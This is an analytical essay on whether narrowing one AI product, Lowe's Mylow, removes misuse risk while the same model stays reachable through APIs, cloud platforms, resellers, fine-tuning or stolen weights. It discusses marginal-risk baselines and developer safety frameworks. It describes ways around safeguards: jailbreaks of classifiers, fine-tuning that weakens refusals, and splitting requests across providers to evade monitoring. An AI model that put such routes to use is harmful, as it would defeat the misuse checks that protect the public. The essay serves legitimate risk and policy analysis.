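# Restricting one AI product while the same model stays accessible: how much risk is removed, and who is deterred

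## Models, products and the ways to reach the same weights

Companies now build many AI products on a few general models. One such product is Mylow, a virtual home improvement assistant on the website of Lowe's, an American chain of home-improvement stores. Lowe's developed it with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT (*Meet Mylow*, 2025). A customer types that they want to hang shelves, or need durable paint for a home with three children, and Mylow replies with steps to follow and things to buy. According to OpenAI (2026), Mylow and a related tool for store staff run on its models and have answered millions of questions.

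Anyone with an OpenAI account can use the company's models without going through Lowe's, either in ChatGPT or through the paid API. Suppose Lowe's limits Mylow, its assistant built on an OpenAI model, strictly to shopping and household projects, so that it declines a request for help with malware. That makes Mylow safer in one respect, but it is less clear that it makes malware any harder to write, because the person who asked can take the request to a general model from OpenAI. OpenAI does not name the model version behind Mylow, so it may not exactly match any one public model, but the person can take the request elsewhere even if the models differ.

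The argument that restricting a product removes little risk assumes that people can still reach the same model in other ways. It depends on the distinction between a model and the products that use it, which everyday talk about "an AI" tends to blur.

### The model and what surrounds it

A general AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it by training it further. Inference means running a trained model to compute an output from an input. With most commercial models, inference happens on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company, so a user's phone sends and receives text but never receives the weights.

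The shopper deals with a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as a combination of one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, that people can interact with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access to several models. Mylow is also a system, though it does a much smaller job than ChatGPT.

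A company can narrow what an AI product does in several ways. The easiest is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the product places before whatever the user types. A topic filter is a separate program that checks requests, replies or both against the subjects the product allows. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a configurable filter of this general kind as part of its Guardrails service, which it says evaluates user inputs and model responses against policies specific to each use. A tool limit restricts what the model can do beyond producing text. For example, a shopping assistant might be able to search the catalogue and check stock, but not run code or send email.

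All of these are separate from the weights. An instruction that limits Mylow to paint and plumbing has no effect on another customer of the same model, whose system prompt may be quite different. A company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data, to get a changed copy that suits its business better. The original weights stay the same, and the developer can keep selling access to them.

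Narrowing limits what a product can be used for, while safeguards target dangerous uses. A single product usually has both. A topic filter on a shopping site blocks requests for a poem and for a poison alike, but the safeguards on a general model are meant to block only the request for a poison. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, monitoring of use, and checks on who holds an account.

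### Seven routes to one set of weights

A route is any way of getting output from a given set of weights. Earlier work on access mostly placed models on a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed, through hosted access and access by API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. Such scales are useful for deciding how to release a model, but less helpful for analysing a restricted product, because one set of weights can be at several levels at once. For example, a retailer's website may offer the model for shopping questions while the developer sells general access to it and another customer fine-tunes it.

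| Route | What it is | Who controls it | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed product | A product confined to one task or subject | The company that offers the product; the developer still controls the model underneath | The product's own limits, on top of the developer's safeguards |
| Provider's own chat product | The developer's general assistant, such as ChatGPT | The developer | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account checks, with no limit to one subject |
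| General API | Paid access through code for any permitted purpose | The developer; the customer writes the system prompt | The developer's standard safeguards |
| Authorised cloud platform | A cloud company that resells access with the developer's consent | The cloud company, under terms agreed with the developer | Trained refusals, use policies, and the cloud company's monitoring and power to suspend accounts |
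| Grey-market reseller | A seller of access whom the provider has not authorised | The reseller, for as long as its accounts survive | Usually the safeguards on the underlying route, but account checks reach the reseller and miss the user |
| Fine-tuning service | A service that trains a copy of the model on the customer's data and hosts the result | The developer or a cloud company; the customer chooses the data | Monitoring and any classifiers around the model; trained refusals may weaken |
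| Stolen copy | The weights themselves, in someone else's hands | Whoever holds the copy | Trained refusals only, and the holder can train those away |

Two products built on the same weights can give users very different amounts of help. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. It put Fable on general sale with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. An older, weaker model answers the flagged requests. Anthropic released Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. However, those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, and the UK government's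 AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a general method of getting past them.

A person who switches from a shopping assistant to a general API can therefore ask about any subject, but may meet a different kind of barrier. How much they gain depends on how well that barrier works. Even if anyone can open an account, they may not be able to get everything the weights can produce.

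Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, gives some customers access to a less restricted version of a model than they can get through the general API. By November 2026 Fable and Mythos had reached version 5.2 and still shared one underlying model. Fable 5.2 blocks tasks such as penetration testing (authorised mock attacks on a computer system) and writing exploits, and organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that business customers who have not gone through that vetting can still use Mythos 5.2 inside the scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities in code, watches for changes and tracks repairs. Limiting the product to certain tasks presumably matters more here than in Mylow's case, since these customers cannot get around the limits by opening an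 ordinary account.

Authorised cloud platforms split control between the model's developer and the cloud provider. Customers can buy Fable 5.2 from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as well as from Anthropic, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. AWS explains that on Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models, each model's developer sets its own acceptable use policy. However, the developer has no access to the accounts in which AWS runs the model, according to AWS's data protection documentation.

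AWS is responsible for monitoring Bedrock, and the rules differ from model to model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. It does not share the retained text with the models' developers, so someone who divided a suspicious project between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock would leave each company with only part of the record. AWS may still share summary information, as its documentation from April 2026 allowed for sharing classifier metrics with developers.

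Customers of fine-tuning services use an altered copy of the model, so the weights are not exactly the same. These services still belong on the list because the copy keeps nearly all of the original's capabilities. Further training can also weaken the refusals the model was trained to give. Safeguards outside the model can stay in place, and AWS noted in the same April documentation that it may run its classifiers on models that customers have fine-tuned.

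A stolen copy has no such layers. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they judged that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A thief would also need somewhere to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta offers for download, cost at least $200,000. Renting machines from a cloud company avoids the upfront expense but requires an account. The paper also points out that once a model runs on private hardware, outsiders can monitor its use poorly, if at all.

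### Developer and deployer

The developer trains the model and controls its weights. The deployer offers users a product that runs on the model. The two roles are fairly easy to tell apart by what each company can switch off. Other writers use different labels. Lowe's would be a downstream developer under Bengio and colleagues' definitions, while *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) would class it as a downstream provider.

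A deployer has considerable control over its own product. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the many ways it can configure a general model for a more specific task. Lowe's can rewrite Mylow's system prompt, tighten its filter or withdraw the product at any time, but it can't add a classifier to ChatGPT or decide who can open an OpenAI account.

A developer can act on several routes at once. It can retrain the model, change the classifiers that guard its own services, and set conditions for cloud companies, as Anthropic did when it required 30-day retention of traffic on both its own and third-party services. Some time after the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. A developer can also monitor deployers. *Structured access* (2022), an early account of controlled release through the cloud, notes that an API provider can monitor the prompts an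 application sends, and so could in theory notice if the application's makers tried to turn a limited chatbot into a more open-ended one than they had promised. The developer can make grey-market resale and theft harder, but it cannot rule them out.

Some companies both develop models and deploy products. Anthropic develops Claude and deploys Claude Security. Amazon makes models, rents out other companies' models through Bedrock, and runs a shopping assistant, Rufus, in its own store. The distinction between the two roles still matters when judging a decision to restrict a product. When Lowe's restricts Mylow, it has done what it can, because it doesn't control ChatGPT. A developer that restricts one of its own products but leaves its general API unchanged has chosen to leave that route open, and it is fair to ask why.

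The question is what restricting one route changes if the others stay open. This matters in practice because companies may want to cite a product's narrow scope in a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear engineering, where, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes, practitioners could rely on well-specified system boundaries. The boundary is harder to draw for a narrowed product. A boundary around Mylow covers a shopping assistant and very little that a malware author would want, while one around the weights covers every route in the table.

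The question about routes concerns access to one set of weights, so it leaves aside the availability of other models. Someone refused through every route to those weights might download a different company's model instead. How much they could then do depends on how capable that model is and how well its safeguards hold, but neither helps measure the value of restricting Mylow while ChatGPT stays open.

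## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

How much risk Lowe's removes by restricting Mylow depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the restricted product with. Absolute risk is the total risk in a situation. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation and the baseline. Suppose that people who use AI to write malware cause 100 units of damage a year when Mylow answers any request, and 99 when it only helps with shopping. The absolute risk with an unrestricted Mylow is then 100, but the marginal risk of leaving it unrestricted is only 1.

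Risk analysts often estimate differences in risk because total risk is so hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Even so, it may be possible to tell that one model is more dangerous than another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach to organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often nobody knows the right answers needed to score either process, so the organisations compare the two with each other. European transport regulation has a comparable principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

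The term "marginal risk" became prominent in AI during a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of these models as the extent to which they increase risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, scams and disinformation, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Their definition allows two baselines, which can lead to very different estimates. An open model that writes good phishing emails may add a lot to what criminals could do with a search engine, but almost nothing to what they could do with a closed model.

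*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises the procedure that Kapoor and colleagues propose. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risks and defences without open models, and then presents evidence on what releasing the weights would add. The analyst also considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The same procedure would work for Mylow. Lowe's would have to list the other routes to the model and the safeguards on each before claiming that a topic filter prevents any malware.

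Williams and colleagues count the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, among the works that spread the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had used the idea to ask for better evidence behind claims that open models were dangerous, but by the time of the report several developers were starting to use it to decide how strong their own safeguards needed to be.

### Five possible baselines

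Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines for advanced models: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A restricted product should also be compared with the same model accessed another way.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What AI adds to search engines, textbooks and human skill | An open model compared with web search |
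| AI as of a past date | What progress since that date has added | A new model compared with the best models of 2023 |
| The developer's previous model | What an upgrade adds | The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with the earlier version |
| Rivals' models | What one model adds to a market that already has others | A new OpenAI model compared with Google's |
| The same weights by another route | What one product adds to the other ways of reaching its model | Mylow compared with ChatGPT |

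In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which type they were using.

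The choice of baseline matters more over time because a post-AI baseline changes as new models are released. If a regulator allowed any model at most 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, fifteen releases, each at the limit, would more than double the risk without anyone breaking the rule. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe as an increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

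Comparing a product with another route to the same weights is an extreme case of using a post-AI baseline, because the model already available is the one behind the product. Almost any product will look harmless by that standard once its model is on general sale. Each of a hundred unrestricted shopping assistants might add almost no risk. Those estimates could well be accurate, but they leave out whatever risk the developer created by putting the model on sale.

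### What a product adds and what restricting it removes

Someone assessing Mylow before its launch would probably ask how much risk it adds, while someone assessing a topic filter would ask how much risk the filter removes. Let *R*(open) be the expected harm when Mylow answers anything, and *R*(narrow) the expected harm when it answers only questions about shopping and household projects, with ChatGPT, the API and every other route the same in both cases. The difference, *R*(open) − *R*(narrow), is both the risk added by leaving Mylow unrestricted and the risk removed by narrowing it.

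If narrowing a product is pointless because ChatGPT is available, then Lowe's deserves no credit for stopping Mylow from helping with malware, but it also does no harm by letting Mylow help. I suspect few people who hold this view would be comfortable with a shop assistant that writes malware on request. They may have other reasons to object, such as the risk of accidents to ordinary customers, but they can't object on the grounds of marginal misuse risk.

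The two answers match only if the other routes stay fixed. For instance, if misuse of Mylow would lead OpenAI to tighten its API, then the effects of leaving Mylow open include the effects of the tighter API.

The results can be odd. Suppose three routes to a model are open, someone wants to use the model to cause a harm of 10, and any one route is enough.

| Routes open | Harm | Harm removed by closing one more route |
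|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | None left to close |

The owner of each route can truthfully say that closing it would remove nothing while the others stay open, but closing all three removes 10. If the owners close them one at a time, the last owner to act gets credit for the full 10, even though that closure would have removed nothing without the other two.

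Marginal risk is the right measure for an owner who must decide alone and knows that the other routes will stay open. It is a poor guide for a developer who controls all three routes, or for owners who could agree to act together. Uncertainty about the other routes also matters, because if there is a 20% chance that neither will work for the person, closing this one removes 2 rather than 0.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide up the 10. Each route's share is the average amount that closing it removes, taken over every order in which the owners could close the routes. Three routes have six possible orders. Each route comes last in two of them, and closing it removes 10 in those two and 0 in the other four. Its share is therefore 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, and the three shares add up to 10.

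Equal shares might be a fair way to split the cost of a joint programme to detect misuse, and they avoid the conclusion that nobody is responsible for any of the harm. However, they don't measure what closing one route would achieve, which is still 0. They also depend on what we count. A company that owns two of the three routes would get 6.7 if we count routes and 5 if we count companies. Opening a fourth route would cut each route's share to 2.5, though the person would be just as dangerous as before. Mylow and ChatGPT would also get equal shares, although OpenAI could cut off both and Lowe's could withdraw only Mylow.

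A forum post titled *Marginal risk is BS* rejects any use of marginal risk in AI policy. The author imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and objects to the idea that it should be responsible only for the danger it adds to that from other laboratories. Williams and colleagues say that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the researchers may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight that AI developers do not face.

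In the discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, one reader suggested that the marginal risk from a single developer should be only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are three to ten frontier developers. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Without one of them it would be 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each had a 1% chance instead, removing one would reduce the total from about 3% to 2%, so its marginal risk would be almost the full 1%. A developer that cites its marginal risk can therefore make its contribution look smallest when the total risk is highest.

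### Safety frameworks that take rivals into account

Several developers use this reasoning in their safety frameworks, the documents explaining how they will manage severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues consider this unusual, and find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

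The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

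OpenAI has since started to rewrite the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

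Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, had a similar clause. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, Anthropic might relax its own measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer contains that clause, but the company has gone further in the same direction. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it used to commit to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues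 that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Anthropic's policy limits how the company can use the argument. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's contribution to the total is limited. And if every competitor with a highly capable model can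 make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its models if necessary.

Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first, and thought that Anthropic had broken its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* said that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company would not keep, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

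Google DeepMind's clause is narrower. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the company may adjust the recommended level of security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The clause concerns protecting the weights from theft more than refusing dangerous requests. Google DeepMind also says certain measures are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

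Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to the three-route example. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. If three models could each enable the same attack, none would meet the threshold, though the attack would still be possible.

These clauses are about other companies' models, and their wording gives a developer little basis for pointing to its own models. OpenAI considers the baseline risk from "non-OpenAI deployments" when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, which would exclude ChatGPT and its own API. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and it could avoid the risks from its own API by changing the API. Lowe's has no control over ChatGPT, so it can reasonably treat ChatGPT as part of the baseline.

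### When the alternative is the same model

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show that weaker safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. A company would have to show that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would make no meaningful difference. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model definitely needed them.

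Comparing two ways of accessing the same model avoids part of this problem, because there is no rival model to assess and a developer knows what safeguards it has put on its own services. But Lowe's, which did not develop the model, may know little more about ChatGPT's safeguards than the public does.

For misuse, the GovAI brief lists three conditions that must hold for the total risk to stay the same, assuming the models are equally capable. One is that bad actors know about the riskier alternative. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because someone might use a famous model without realising that a less well-known one would help them more. This condition is much easier to meet in Mylow's case. Anyone who thinks of asking a hardware store's assistant for malware has surely heard of ChatGPT, and they don't need to know that OpenAI's models are behind both. They are less likely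 to know about a grey-market reseller.

Switching must also take little effort or money. According to the brief, it usually does, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult because of the computing power and technical work involved. Moving between two hosted services with the same weights is easier, since the person can paste in the same request and expect the model to be about as capable. They may still need a new account or a way to pay, and they may run into stronger safeguards, even though the weights are identical.

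The remaining condition is that bad actors gain nothing by using two risky models together (no "complementarities"). Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely to hold for different models, which may have different strengths. It is much more plausible here, because two copies of the same weights have the same strengths. But the products built on them may have different tools, and splitting a project between Anthropic's API and Bedrock could still help someone avoid notice.

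Identical weights therefore support the view that narrowing Mylow removes little misuse risk, mainly because there is no difference in capability. But they don't settle the question for every product. Some Claude Security customers get a less restricted version of the model than the general API offers them. If Anthropic loosened the scanner's limits, the change could add a good deal of risk even though the weights were already on general sale. The baseline has to be what people can actually get through the other routes.

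### Shared responsibility and the law

A company that cites other routes in its defence might not persuade a court. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other mines. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker. These courts set aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

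The analogy fits some cases better than others. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but someone who writes malware with ChatGPT may never have opened Mylow. Lowe's would then have contributed nothing to the harm, even if Mylow would have helped. If the person used Mylow, the example suggests that Lowe's might not escape liability by showing that ChatGPT would have done the same. Williams and colleagues present this as a risk in principle and do not attempt a full legal analysis.

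Regulators also have to decide which alternatives to include in the baseline. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can apparently compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect the weights. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a developer can do the same when choosing measures against other risks.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more explicit. It requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from information a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a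 foundation model, such as a textbook. The exclusion therefore doesn't apply when the only other source is another company's foundation model.

California chose something close to a no-AI baseline for information. OpenAI could not use the exclusion by showing that Claude gives the same instructions, or that people can get them from ChatGPT as well as from Mylow. The exclusion does not cover a cyberattack that a model carries out itself, because that is more than information. The law places duties on the companies that train frontier models, so it would not require Lowe's to assess the risk Mylow adds.

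## The argument that narrowing removes little risk, with a worked example

The argument against relying on a narrowed product has three premises:

1. Another route gives the same harmful help as the product gave before narrowing.
2. Determined actors can reach that route at a cost they will pay.
3. Most of the expected harm comes from determined actors.

If all three hold, narrowing one product removes little expected harm, because the people responsible for most of it switch to another route. A determined actor here is someone who values the harmful result enough to pay for the next available route, so who counts as determined depends on that route's price. Someone who would spend $200 on malware is a determined actor if misusing the general API costs $50, but not if it costs $300.

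The claim that determined actors cause "most" of the expected harm also needs a number. If they cause 60% of it, narrowing could still remove up to 40%, which few people would call a small reduction. The argument is strong only if their share is very high.

### What would make each premise false

Another route may give less help if it has better safeguards, runs more slowly or lacks a useful tool. Mylow and ChatGPT both run on OpenAI's models, so the main uncertainty is how much help ChatGPT's safeguards would block.

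Anthropic used a version of this premise in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the capability in the demonstration was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after nineteen days.

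Anthropic compared Fable with rival models rather than with other routes to the same weights, but the reasoning is the same. Its claim covered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that Fable had found in one demonstration. It did not show that other models could match whatever Fable might do without its safeguards. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, opposed the shutdown and made a broader comparison in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, citing a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten tries, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed it in three. Krikorian accepted that this did not prove the models were equally capable, and ten tries are too few to tell them apart.

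The premise about cost fails if the people who matter cannot obtain or afford the other route. A developer can vet customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos. It can also try to keep jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, expensive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend, then trains the model and its classifiers to resist them.

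Some risk estimates, such as those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), assume that attackers already have the AI capabilities they need. The paper acknowledges that access depends on whether attackers can get around safeguards, and predicts that modeling this explicitly will become more important.

US export law has a formal test for a similar question, whether foreign supplies have made a national security control pointless. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issued the Fable order, can make this assessment. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the foreign item must be of comparable quality, available in fact, and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, performance and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

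For most countries, an item does not ordinarily count as available if buyers can get it only with a licence from a government that cooperates on export controls. By analogy, an API that gives dangerous help only to vetted customers would not count as an open route. The President can keep a control in place even when an item counts as available, but must then negotiate to eliminate the foreign supply. Lowe's could similarly narrow Mylow and press OpenAI to strengthen ChatGPT's safeguards.

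The premise that most harm comes from determined actors is wrong if the harm is caused by many people who would give up at the first obstacle, or if much of it is accidental.

### Safeguards in series, routes in parallel

Developers often defend a product by citing its layers of protection, and layers do help a great deal on a single route. Suppose a harmful request to Mylow has to get past a topic filter, the model's trained refusals and a classifier that checks the reply. These safeguards are in series, so the person gets help only if all three fail. If each misses one harmful request in ten, and they fail independently, all three miss one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

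The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states for the same calculation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the other nine add no protection to the first. The example is about ways to align AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to filters. A request disguised as a question about garden chemicals might get past both Mylow's topic filter and the model's refusals for the same reason.

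Repeated attempts also wear down a series of safeguards. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success as

*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*

where *p* is the chance that one defence fails, *n* the number of defences and *N* the number of attempts. With three defences that each fail 10% of the time, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fourth defence of the same quality cuts that to about 10%.

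The person needs only one route to work, so adding a route can only make the model easier to misuse. Suppose a general API lets through one harmful request in ten, while Mylow lets through one in a thousand. Someone who knows both will use the API. If Lowe's added a fourth filter that cut Mylow's rate to one in ten thousand, that person's chance of getting help would still be one in ten.

In computer security, the standard way to draw this is an attack tree, which Bruce Schneier described in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. The cost of each route is the total cost of its steps, and the cost of the goal is that of the cheapest route.

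In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. The owner pays that person more, which raises the price of a bribe by $60,000, to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the next cheapest method, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to threaten the person.

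Even adding up the costs of only the required steps can overstate the cost of an attack. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then an office door. One forged badge opens both, so the intruder pays for only one forgery. An attacker saves money in the same way when a single jailbreak defeats two safeguards.

Anyone who uses Mylow has to get past both its topic filter and OpenAI's safeguards, but the filter has no effect on anyone who uses ChatGPT. Someone who steals the model's weights can bypass every hosted product and can often remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which is why Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends protecting weights.

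### The cost formula

Few safeguards make misuse impossible, so it helps to think of them as making it harder. Anthropic similarly said it aimed for any jailbreak of Fable 5 to either unlock very little or require a great deal of resources to produce.

Let *v* be the value of the harmful result to a person, in dollars. Let *c* be the cost of getting help from the product, including time and effort, and *m* the cost of the cheapest other route. The person tries if *v* is greater than the lower of the two costs, min(*c*, *m*). Narrowing raises the product's cost from *c* to *c′*, so it stops exactly the people for whom

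min(*c*, *m*) < *v* ≤ min(*c′*, *m*)

and removes the harm they would have caused. If the other route was already as cheap as the product, both ends of the range equal *m* and narrowing stops nobody.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came close to this in January 2026. After Grok drew condemnation for generating undressed images of women and children, xAI stopped most users of the social network X from making images with it unless they paid for a subscription. The separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Six days later Matthews (2026), in the *Washington Times*, quoted a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics who could still generate nudity on Grok's own website in ways that Grok on X no longer allowed. Anyone who knew about the app or the website had another route at little or no extra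 cost.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people would misuse a model if doing so were easy enough, and they fall into three groups.

| Group | People | Value of the result to each (*v*) | Expected harm from each | Expected harm from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 900 | $5 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Opportunists | 90 | $200 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Highly determined actors | 10 | $20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

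The total expected harm is 1,099,000. Misusing the product costs $1 before narrowing, so everyone does it. Narrowing raises the cost to $500, but the same help costs $50 through a general API.

The cheapest route now costs $50 instead of $1. The casual users give up, while the opportunists and the highly determined actors move to the API. Narrowing has stopped 90% of the people but prevented only 0.8% of the expected harm. A company that counted only the people it turned away would greatly overestimate how much risk it had removed.

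Once misusing the product costs $50, a stronger filter would not reduce the risk further, because everyone left has a cheaper option. Even withdrawing the product would remove only the same 0.8%.

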